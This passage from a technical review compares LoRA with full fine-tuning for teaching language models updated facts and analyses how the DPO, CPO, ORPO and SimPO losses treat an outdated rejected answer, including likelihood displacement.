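The best LoRA run used ten times the learning rate of the best full run, which is consistent with the earlier work. Its lead of 0.025 comes from the best of twelve attempts, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Rank 32 also matched full training on recent events, but on older ones it scored at most 0.465, against 0.50 for full training. A repeat on Llama-3.2-3B gave 0.540 for full training, 0.534 for rank 256, 0.525 for rank 128 and 0.484 for the untrained model. In these experiments, LoRA used less memory but was not measurably faster.

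It is less clear that the models learned facts. Only about 1% of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the training set. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last crawl, about events no training document could have reported. Five of the six models improved on these too. The average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the ordinary post-cut-off questions, so much of the gain must come from something other than recall, such as better guesses about what is plausible in 2025. For Gemma, the question format probably contributed. Full training raised its true/false score from 0.49 to 0.60 on recent events and from 0.53 to 0.63 on older ones, but its multiple-choice scores hardly moved. LoRA therefore matched full training on a broad update, and may not match it when a model has to reproduce thousands of names and dates exactly.

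The side effects were small on average, with each model's mean accuracy across thirteen general benchmarks staying within 0.01 of its starting value. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, mostly rose, by up to 0.04. The clearest loss was on CommonsenseQA, where OLMo2-1B fell from 0.57 to 0.50 and OLMo2-7B from 0.64 to 0.58. Both were among the three models that gained most on the news questions. Öncel and colleagues say that no model lost more than 0.02 on any other benchmark, but in their detailed results OLMo2-7B also fell from 0.92 to 0.88 in basic arithmetic.

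Averages also hide how many individual answers changed. OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true/false questions about events before its cut-off, and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons from runs with different settings, models that gained more correct answers also lost more, at a rate of roughly 0.6 for each one gained.

Repeated web pages probably limited how much the models forgot. About 60–70% of the addresses in each crawl had appeared in earlier crawls, so the models trained on old material along with the new. This may also be why Llama-3.2-3B's score on pre-cut-off events barely changed after three successive six-month updates (0.536 before, 0.535 after). Training only on a list of corrections doesn't give the model this repeated exposure to old material.

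### Does LoRA learn less?

The titles *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* and *LoRA Without Regret* suggest opposite answers, but the results mostly agree. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either billions of tokens of plain text or a much smaller set of exercises with answers. These were the best test scores:

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
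|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Programming exercises, 73 million tokens | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics exercises, 103 million tokens | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the large text collections but matched it on the exercises, although in programming this took rank 256. After four passes through the programming exercises, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7%. Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes that full fine-tuning made on the Python code, and found it 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks. They add that this does not rule out a low-rank solution, since nothing in full fine-tuning favors one.

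Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately in each case. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same pace on instruction and reasoning data. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. The lab attributes this to adapters running out of capacity and acknowledges that LoRA underperforms when the dataset is very large.

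This conflicts with the result of the web-page update, where LoRA tied with full training on 6 billion tokens. Most of the difference probably arises because general web text resembles the models' earlier training data, whereas Llama-2-7B had much to learn about Python. The tests also differed, since writing a working program demands more than judging whether a news statement is true.

Another weakness of the evidence from Thinking Machines Lab, when it comes to new facts, is that the supervised experiments measured the average loss over all tokens. Only a few tokens in an article about Norvale depend on the mayor's name, so two models can have almost the same average loss even if only one can name the mayor.

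### Room for many facts

Tan and colleagues measured capacity directly by training models to memorize sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern, so any improvement in prediction must come from stored information. On a very small model, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained weight, while LoRA stored 3.40 at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. On two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight and were still improving when training stopped.

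Where the adapter was placed mattered as much as its size. A transformer layer contains attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately. On the very small model, with about 37,000 trained weights, an adapter stored 3.06 bits per weight on the MLP matrices and 2.03 on the attention matrices. On the smaller Qwen model, the difference was more than fourfold. Thinking Machines Lab also found attention-only adapters weaker on its tasks, as did Biderman and colleagues on theirs. Hu and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices, and many later researchers copied them, so some older results understate what LoRA can do.

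Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a seven-billion-weight model could hold about 80 million bits. The untrained model assigned "Ivo Marchetti" a probability of 0.0054, which corresponds to 7.5 bits. Memorizing the new mayor's name therefore takes about 7.5 bits, plus whatever is needed to keep other answers unchanged. Ignoring that extra capacity, even this modest adapter has room for about ten million such facts.

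In practice, adapters fail far sooner. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B invented telephone numbers and changes to well-known facts, in sets of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. At every rank, performance fell as the sets grew, and it fell earliest at low ranks. Yet 20,000 tokens carry at most about 340,000 bits, even if every token is picked at random from Llama's vocabulary, while a rank-1 adapter on all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, which could hold 6 million bits at 2 bits each. The adapters probably failed because training did not find a way to store the facts, and a higher rank seems to make finding a way easier. More training might also help, since Tan and colleagues trained for between 16,000 and 256,000 steps.

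The two groups disagree about which rank is most efficient per trained weight. Tan and colleagues found that storage per weight rose between rank 1 and rank 16. Back and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model could learn per trained weight at a set accuracy or better peaked at a low rank and then declined. They tested ranks up to 1,024 and required reliable recall, which is closer to what an engineer wants. Splitting the telephone numbers among several small adapters worked better than using one large adapter of the same total size, as long as the right adapter was always active. In a test on research papers where a search system had to choose the adapter, it often chose the wrong one, and the split could do worse than a single adapter.

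Two experiments suggest that LoRA can be unreliable for teaching lists of facts. In *User as Engram* (2026), every adapter of rank 8 or more reached full recall of 100 facts, but a rank-64 adapter gave the right answer first for only 38% of 1,000 facts. The 100-fact adapters covered only attention matrices and trained for 2,000 steps. If the larger test used the same set-up, both limits may have contributed to the drop. Wang and Li (2024), in *Semantic are Beacons*, taught older models 100 facts at a time and found LoRA less accurate than full fine-tuning. Facts whose old and new answers differed by similar amounts seemed to interfere with one another. Even when they taught Llama-2-7B a single fact, in 71% of LoRA's failures the model's new answer was further in meaning from the correct one than its old answer had been. A model trained on "Ivo Marchetti" might instead give a third name that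 resembles neither mayor's.

So LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning when the rank is low, the adapters cover only the attention matrices, or training is short, and each of these does more harm as the list of facts grows. For a few dozen corrections, rank 8 or 16 on all the matrices is probably enough. For thousands, the rank should start at 128 or more, and recall should be checked fact by fact, because the average loss can be low even when the model hasn't learned many of the names.

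### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting as a fall in the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on Python code, the model scored 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with LoRA at rank 256. After training on the programming exercises, it scored 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. After training on mathematics, the two methods scored within a percentage point of each other. Forgetting increased with rank, so raising the rank to fit more facts reduces LoRA's protection against forgetting.

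A model that learns less will forget less, so forgetting should be compared between models that have learned equally well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with RoBERTa, a small and old language model, on six classification tasks. At equal accuracy, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, but this depended on the settings. With a high learning rate, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA also forgot more with α fixed at 8 than with α set to twice the rank, although it did equally well on the task.

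Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the forgetting to a difference in the weights. Any matrix is a sum of row-and-column products, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the strongest existing products, while LoRA adds a few strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that resemble none of them. To test whether these cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics. Reducing it to 30% of its original strength cut forgetting by a third and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening comparable original products instead made forgetting worse. Other researchers have also found that LoRA only partly prevents forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained with ordinary LoRA lost a substantial amount of earlier ability, and that a penalty on harmful changes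 recovered about four percentage points.

The web-page update is a small counterexample. Gemma-3-1B's score in basic arithmetic fell from 0.55 to 0.53 with full training at its best learning rate, and to 0.51 or lower in all twelve LoRA runs. Neither this result nor the earlier tests show whether a model keeps the individual facts it knew before, such as the names of other towns' mayors.

Repeated updates may reverse LoRA's advantage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at low ranks, because each round added new intruders. The tasks had little in common and the model was small, so monthly updates of similar facts might cause less forgetting. An engineer can avoid the risk by keeping the original weights unchanged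 and training a fresh adapter on the whole current list of facts each time. If the new adapter performs poorly, removing it restores the original model exactly.

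## How CPO, ORPO and SimPO use a rejected answer

Supervised training lowers the probability of the old answer, "Ada Brook", only as a side effect of raising that of the new one, "Ivo Marchetti". CPO, ORPO and SimPO train on both names and can lower the old answer's probability directly. CPO was designed for translation, and ORPO and SimPO for chat responses. In those tasks both answers are usually plausible, but when a model is taught a corrected fact, the new answer starts out very improbable and the old one very probable. This difference affects how each loss behaves.

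All three objectives descend from DPO, and the same notation works for all four. Let ℓ⁺ be the total log-probability of the chosen answer and ℓ⁻ that of the rejected answer. A bar over either letter means the average per token. The worked example uses rounder numbers than before:

| Answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo Marchetti (chosen) | 3 | −6 | −2 | 0.0025 |
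| Ada Brook (rejected) | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.37 |

Each loss also uses the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The quantity −log σ(u) is close to zero when u is large and positive, and close to −u when u is large and negative.

### DPO and its reference model

Before DPO, developers usually trained on preferences in two stages. They trained a reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The reference was normally the language model as it stood before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the second stage:

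$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as σ of the difference between their rewards. Z(x) depends only on the question, so it cancels in that difference. What remains contains only the language model's own probabilities, and training can maximize the probability of the observed preferences directly:

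$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell^+ - \ell^+_{\text{ref}}) - (\ell^- - \ell^-_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

DPO therefore needs no reward model, but it still needs the reference model as a baseline. An answer's score is β times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, the preferred and rejected answers both score zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693, however much their probabilities differ.

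This baseline can be a problem when replacing a fact, because the old answer starts 5 ahead in log-probability and the DPO loss depends only on changes in that gap. With β = 0.1, the push still has 76% of its initial strength when the two answers become equally likely, so training continues past that point. With β = 1, only 1.3% remains, so training nearly stops there. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, observed a similar mismatch on chat data. Among the training pairs that a DPO-trained model scored in the right order, almost half still had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response.

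### CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted a translation model to avoid translations that were adequate but flawed. For each sentence they collected three translations, from GPT-4, their own model and a human, and paired the best-scoring with the worst-scoring. They objected to DPO's reference model because it doubled memory use and processing time. If the reference instead gave every answer the same probability, its two terms would cancel, leaving

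$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell^+ - \ell^-)\big)$$

Xu and colleagues prove that this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reference is an ideal model that already matches the preferred translations, whereas in ordinary DPO it is the model before preference training. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), a paper on translation, calls the change an "ad-hoc modification". But the change has a clear advantage for correcting facts, because the contrast now measures the actual gap between the model's probabilities for the two answers.

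Xu and colleagues also required the trained model to stay close to the distribution of preferred translations. This constraint reduces to a supervised term on the chosen answer, and the full CPO loss is

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell^+ - \ell^-)\big) - \ell^+$$

They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on a model with 13 billion weights for one pass through about 22,000 pairs, with β = 0.1. The table shows average scores from the evaluation model KIWI-XXL for translation out of English.

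| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.66 |
| Supervised, on the preferred translations | 82.42 |
| DPO | 82.07 |
| CPO | 85.74 |

KIWI-XXL was also used to help choose the training pairs, but in a test on Chinese-to-English translation, human raters preferred the CPO model too. Removing either term of the loss lowered the scores. Adding the supervised term to ordinary DPO improved it significantly, so the lack of that term probably explains much of DPO's poor result.

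Dropping the reference model saves less time and memory than Xu and colleagues suggest. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which also has no reference model, took about 20% less running time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. An engineer using DPO can also calculate the reference log-probabilities once, before training. With LoRA, the engineer can switch off the adapter and use the frozen original weights as the reference. For a few hundred corrections, saving time and memory is a weak reason to avoid DPO.

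### ORPO

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from a problem in supervised training. Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from a chat dataset, and the rejected responses became more likely too, probably because they shared the language and style of the chosen ones. A bare "Ada Brook" could become more likely in the same way if a model that used to answer in full sentences learns to reply with only a name. The paper attributes the rise to the lack of any penalty on other tokens in cross-entropy, but that explanation is incomplete, because the gradient of cross-entropy does push down every competing token at the same position.

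Their remedy adds a penalty to the supervised loss. Let P be the exponential of an answer's average log-probability, which is a typical probability per token, and let its odds be P/(1 − P). The ORPO loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\bar{\ell}^{+} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P^+}{1-P^+} - \log \frac{P^-}{1-P^-}\right)$$

Hong and colleagues intended the penalty to be mild, and set λ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2. They turned pretrained models into chat models in a single stage, without the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

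ORPO computes odds from an average per token, so it is not literally true that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the answer than not, which is how Hong and colleagues describe them. For example, "Ada Brook" has a probability of 0.37, so its real odds are 0.58, but ORPO uses P = 0.61 and gets odds of 1.54.

The odds of an answer are almost equal to its probability P when P is low, but they grow without limit as P approaches 1. In the gradient of the penalty, using odds multiplies each answer's term by 1/(1 − P), which is 1.16 for the new answer and 2.54 for the old one. (The paper's text states at one point that this factor is larger for unlikely answers, but its formula gives the reverse.) A probability close to 1 is normally hard to change because its log-probability has a small gradient, and the factor compensates for that. This is useful for correcting outdated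 facts, since the model often gives the old answer with high confidence.

### SimPO

Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match what guides generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-probability per token. Their loss compares the two averages and subtracts a target margin γ:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\bar{\ell}^{+} - \bar{\ell}^{-}) - \gamma\big)$$

SimPO has no reference model and no supervised term. The ratio γ/β is the gap in average log-probability between the new and old answers at which the push to separate them has fallen to half its maximum strength. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gap is 0.5, so the new answer's typical probability per token is 1.65 times the old answer's. Training continues to widen the gap beyond this point, but with less and less force.

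In the main experiments, β was 2 or 2.5 and γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. A later run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used a β of 10 and a γ of 3. The learning rates were all 0.000001 or lower. Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate greatly affected the results and that the best rate differed between objectives.

AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare a model's chat responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. On this benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.7% after SimPO, 40.3% after DPO, 28.9% after CPO and 28.5% after ORPO. This ranking is a poor guide to how well each method teaches facts, because the judge can reward structure and detail as well as accuracy.

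Averaging also matters more in chat. When Meng and colleagues removed it for a Mistral model, the win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive responses. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%. When the two answers are names, they usually differ by only a token or two, so a summed score would do less harm.

### The four losses on one pair

For the example pair, the losses before training are as follows. The natural logarithm applies throughout.

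| Loss and settings | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | −log σ(0) | 0.693 |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | −log σ(−0.6 + 0.1) + 6 = 0.974 + 6 | 6.974 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 2 + 0.1 × 2.384 | 2.238 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −log σ(−4 + 1 − 1) | 4.018 |

ORPO's penalty of 2.384 comes from odds of 0.157 for the new answer and 1.541 for the old one. The logarithm of their ratio is −2.287, and −log σ(−2.287) is 2.384.

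The totals cannot be compared because each loss has its own scale. The gradients are more informative, so the next table shows how fast each loss falls as the total log-probability of the new answer rises, and as that of the old answer falls.

| Loss | Upward push on the new answer | Downward push on the old answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| CPO | 1.062 | 0.062 | 17 |
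| ORPO | 0.368 | 0.115 | 3.2 |
| SimPO | 0.655 | 0.982 | 0.67 |

CPO starts out as supervised training with a slight extra push against the old answer, "Ada Brook". It would first make the new answer, "Ivo Marchetti", more likely, and the old answer would become less likely mostly because the new one takes its place. ORPO also starts by making the new answer more likely, but it pushes noticeably harder against the old one than CPO does. DPO pushes equally on both. SimPO pushes harder on each token of the old answer, because it divides by length and "Ada Brook" is the shorter name. If the old answer had three tokens and the new one two, SimPO would instead push 1.5 times as hard on each token of the new answer.

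These ratios depend on the settings. If the training software averages CPO's supervised loss over tokens, CPO's ratio falls from 17 to 6.4. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers ORPO's ratio from 3.2 to 1.5. Using SimPO's β = 2 in CPO would change CPO's contrast from weak to strong.

With β = 0.1, CPO's push against the old answer weakens very slowly, and it keeps 43% of its initial strength even when the old answer's log-probability is 10 below the new one's. SimPO uses a much larger β, so its push fades quickly once the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities exceeds γ/β.

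### Which tokens the contrast moves

Suppose each answer is a single token. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term shared by the whole vocabulary, so the shared term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\log p_{\text{Ivo}} - \log p_{\text{Ada}} = z_{\text{Ivo}} - z_{\text{Ada}}$$

A pure contrast therefore raises the logit of "Ivo", lowers the logit of "Ada" by the same amount and does not push any other logit. Supervised training lowers the logit of every token except "Ivo". The table shows the first push on the logits for the earlier case, in which "Ada" has a probability of 0.6, "Ivo" has 0.1 and all other tokens share 0.3. The settings are unchanged.

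| Loss | Ivo | Ada | All others in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +0.90 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| DPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| CPO | +0.95 | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| ORPO | +1.02 | −0.76 | −0.26 |
| SimPO | +1.98 | −1.98 | 0 |

The distribution of each push matters more than its size, because the learning rate rescales the whole row. While the old answer is the more probable of the two, ORPO's penalty also raises the other tokens a little, so their total is −0.26 instead of −0.30 and the penalty is not quite a pure contrast.

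If the model's main alternative to the true answer is "Ada", a contrast with "Ada" lowers the logit that most needs lowering. If the model also gives some probability to "Carl", DPO and SimPO do not lower Carl's logit, but the supervised term in CPO and ORPO does. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains a model on small corrections to its own reasoning, using cross-entropy on the corrected words. It raises the alternative of a DPO loss, which would also push down the original words, but leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

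With longer answers, the contrast may train only some of the tokens. Suppose a correction changes "4 March 2025" to "4 March 2026". The day and month are the same tokens in the same context in both answers, so their contributions to the contrast cancel, and it trains only the year. Supervised training also reinforces the day and month. The same cancellation occurs in SimPO if the two answers have equal lengths.

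When the answers differ starting at the first token, as the mayors' names do, the two-logit result holds only at that token. After "Ivo", the positive half of the contrast acts like supervised training on the rest of the name. After "Ada", the negative half acts alone and pushes down "Brook", which shifts probability to other surnames. The model could then lower the loss a lot by learning that "Brook" does not follow "Ada". It would still begin its answer with "Ada" and might give another wrong name, such as "Ada Lovelace".

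### How the new answer can become less likely

The Lovelace case satisfies the contrast without making the new answer any more likely. Training can even make it less likely. Suppose the log-probability of "Ivo Marchetti" falls from −6 to −8 while that of "Ada Brook" falls from −1 to −20:

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.168 |
| CPO, contrast only | 0.974 | 0.263 |
| CPO, whole loss | 6.974 | 8.263 |
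| ORPO | 2.238 | 2.667 |
| SimPO | 4.018 | 0.000001 |

The new answer's probability has fallen from 0.0025 to 0.0003, yet the DPO loss has also fallen and the SimPO loss is close to its minimum. The gap between the two log-probabilities can grow without limit as the old answer's probability falls, but the new answer's log-probability cannot rise above zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the DPO loss for different pairs of probabilities and finds it lowest when the rejected answer's probability is near zero, regardless of the chosen answer's probability.

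Pal and colleagues (2024) were among the first to report this problem in training. According to Meng and colleagues, Pal's group saw that it could hinder learning from pairs of mathematical answers that differ in a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the problem likelihood displacement, meaning that the probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss.

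The logit calculation does not predict it. If training could set each logit separately, raising "Ivo" and lowering "Ada" would always make "Ivo" more probable. But at each position, a model computes all its logits from the same hidden vector, which summarizes the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden vector. Any change to the hidden vector therefore changes many logits at once.

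In a toy example, three tokens compete, each with a two-number vector: (2, 1) for "Ivo", (2, −1) for "Ada" and (0, 3) for "Carl". Suppose training changes only the hidden vector. The contrast moves it in the direction of Ivo's vector minus Ada's, which is (0, 2). Adding t times this difference to the hidden vector raises Ivo's logit by 2t, lowers Ada's by 2t and raises Carl's by 6t.

| Distance moved, t | Ada | Ivo | Carl | log p(Ivo) − log p(Ada) |
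|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.92 | +0.21 |

The contrast improves throughout, and by the end "Ivo" is more probable than "Ada". But "Ivo" has lost more than half its probability, and "Carl", which was in neither answer, has 92%. The first number in the vectors is the same for "Ivo" and "Ada", so it cancels, leaving only the second number, which is larger for "Carl" than for "Ivo".

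Razin and colleagues derive the general version, in which displacement of a one-token answer is worse when the two answers' vectors are similar and when other tokens' vectors point in the direction of the difference between them. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which raises the chosen answer's probability, so displacement does not always occur.

### What experiments on displacement found

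In deliberately simple tests, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. They repeated each test with ten prompts and recorded the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
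| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "Yes", also a variant of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "Sure" |

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to another spelling of the same word, but harmful when it moves to an answer with the opposite meaning, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes". For Norvale, a shift to "Mayor Ivo Marchetti" would be harmless, while a shift to a third person's name would be harmful.

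The same thing happened in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals, and making the rejected one less likely had apparently made the chosen one less likely too.

They devised a score called CHES to predict which pairs would make the chosen answer less likely. It adds up the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. On two chat datasets, training on groups of pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of words that differed between the answers, which Pal and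 colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the drops.

A longer chosen answer tends to have a lower CHES score because the sum of its hidden embeddings is larger. That should help the answer "Ivo Marchetti" under DPO and under CPO's contrast, which both use total log-probabilities. SimPO removes this advantage by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related mechanism called the squeezing effect. Pushing one token down raises the logits of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable one gains most. In the toy example, pushing down "Ada" alone when its probability is 0.6 raises the probabilities of both "Ivo" and "Carl". But if "Ada" has already fallen to 0.01, with "Ivo" at 0.10 and "Carl" at 0.89, pushing "Ada" down further raises the probability of "Carl" and lowers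 that of "Ivo".

Ren and Sutherland find the effect strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely. They also report that the model's confidence in both answers falls faster when it has had more supervised training before DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already avoids but that training still pushes down considerably. CPO's contrast term fades slowly, so it also keeps pushing down such answers, although CPO's supervised term counteracts the effect.

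Replacing an outdated fact starts from different probabilities than in most of this evidence. In the one-token tests, earlier supervised training had already made the chosen answers very likely, so their probability could fall a long way. When a fact is replaced, the new answer starts out improbable and the old one likely. In the formula by Razin and colleagues for one-token answers, the new answer must gain probability at first if the old one holds nearly all of it. In the toy example too, "Ivo" rose slightly before it fell. The risk that the new answer loses probability therefore comes later, once the old answer has lost its lead and training keeps pushing the old answer down. If the model never favored the rejected answer, such as an invented name, this risk may exist from the start.

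Other pairs in the data can add to the problem. Razin and colleagues show that an answer loses probability when it is the rejected answer to another prompt. If Marchetti led the town council before becoming mayor, "Ivo Marchetti" would be the chosen answer to one question and the rejected answer to another, and training on each pair would partly undo the effect of the other.

### How far a supervised term prevents it

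The supervised term in CPO and ORPO rises whenever the new answer becomes less likely. In the earlier example of displacement, this raised the total loss for both methods even though their contrast terms improved. How strongly the supervised term protects the new answer follows from the ratios in the table of pushes.

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and let a and b be the upward and downward pushes. A small training step moves the weights in the direction a·g⁺ − b·g⁻, so the new answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

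$$a\,\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - b\; g^+ \cdot g^-$$

This is negative only if the two gradients point in similar directions and g⁻ is more than a/b times as long as g⁺. At the start of training on the example, g⁻ would have to be more than 17 times as long as g⁺ with CPO and more than 3.2 times as long with ORPO. With DPO it would only have to be longer than g⁺, and with SimPO 0.67 times the length of g⁺ could be enough. CPO's ratio can never fall below 11 while β is 0.1, because the contrast adds at most 0.1 to each of a and b. ORPO's ratio rises as the old answer becomes less likely and the penalty shrinks. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent on one pair. Common training software also rescales the gradients, and other examples change the same weights, so the ratios indicate relative risk and do not guarantee safety.

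SimPO is more exposed because it has no supervised term and its length averaging gives more weight to the push on the old answer when that answer is shorter. Its target margin, γ, can make this worse. Meng and colleagues found that as γ increased, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell, while performance improved at first and then declined.

Razin and colleagues prove that a supervised term always pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, but not always enough to outweigh the contrastive term. In their refusal experiment, adding the supervised term to DPO kept the refusal rate from falling. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and raised the rate further. Their theory covers CPO and SimPO but leaves ORPO to future work, so the case for ORPO rests mainly on its formula.

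Discarding 95% of the pairs is impractical for someone with a fixed list of facts to correct. An engineer could instead use the score to find risky pairs and train on those with the supervised loss alone. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the fall to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Its training method also keeps all the data, and reduces the fall by favoring flatter regions.

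Adding a supervised term to SimPO is simpler, and Meng and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.65% to 64.06%, but the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The gain may justify the loss for factual corrections, which resemble mathematics problems more than open-ended chat because they require one particular answer. However, neither test measured newly taught facts.

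Removing the negative push altogether would avoid displacement, but the model might also generalize less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO loss and found that the positive half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its training targets. The negative half had no clear effect on those targets, but later in training it affected behavior on data unlike the training set. The paper suggests that this may be why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. If the same holds for facts, the rejected answer would affect rephrasings of the trained question more than the question itself.

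## Outdated answers as rejected samples

"Ada Brook" is the natural rejected answer to "Who is the mayor of Norvale?", but only if the model would give that answer. If it wouldn't, lowering the name's probability does little good and can make another wrong answer more likely through the squeezing effect.

### Where the rejected answer comes from

The rejected answer can come from an old record, from the model itself, or from a person or another model asked to write a plausible alternative. Whichever source is used, the chosen answer to "Who is the mayor of Norvale?" is "The mayor of Norvale is Ivo Marchetti."

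| Source | Rejected answer | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Documented old answer | The mayor of Norvale is Ada Brook. | The model still gives the documented answer |
| The model's own current answer | Whatever it writes today, perhaps "The mayor of Norvale is Carl Brook." | Any answer that differs from the new one is wrong |
| Generated alternative | The mayor of Norvale is Lena Voss. | The model finds the invented answer plausible |

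Documented outdated answers are the easiest to collect in bulk. A dated database lists the previous holder of each post, and the CodeSync benchmark pairs legacy and updated software calls. But the model may not give the documented answer. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) started from 145 outdated functions in eight Python libraries, each with a documented replacement. They had three coding models complete real code at points where programmers had used the replacement, and kept an example only if the outdated function appeared in at least one of five sampled completions. Depending on the model, 76 to 81 of the 145 functions remained. Some of the rest may have lacked example code, but many were probably dropped because the models did not use them.

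Five samples will almost always include an answer that has a high probability. If "Ada Brook" has a probability of 0.72, it appears at least once in five samples 99.8% of the time. An answer with a probability of 0.1 appears at least once 41% of the time, so this filter also keeps some answers that the model rarely gives.

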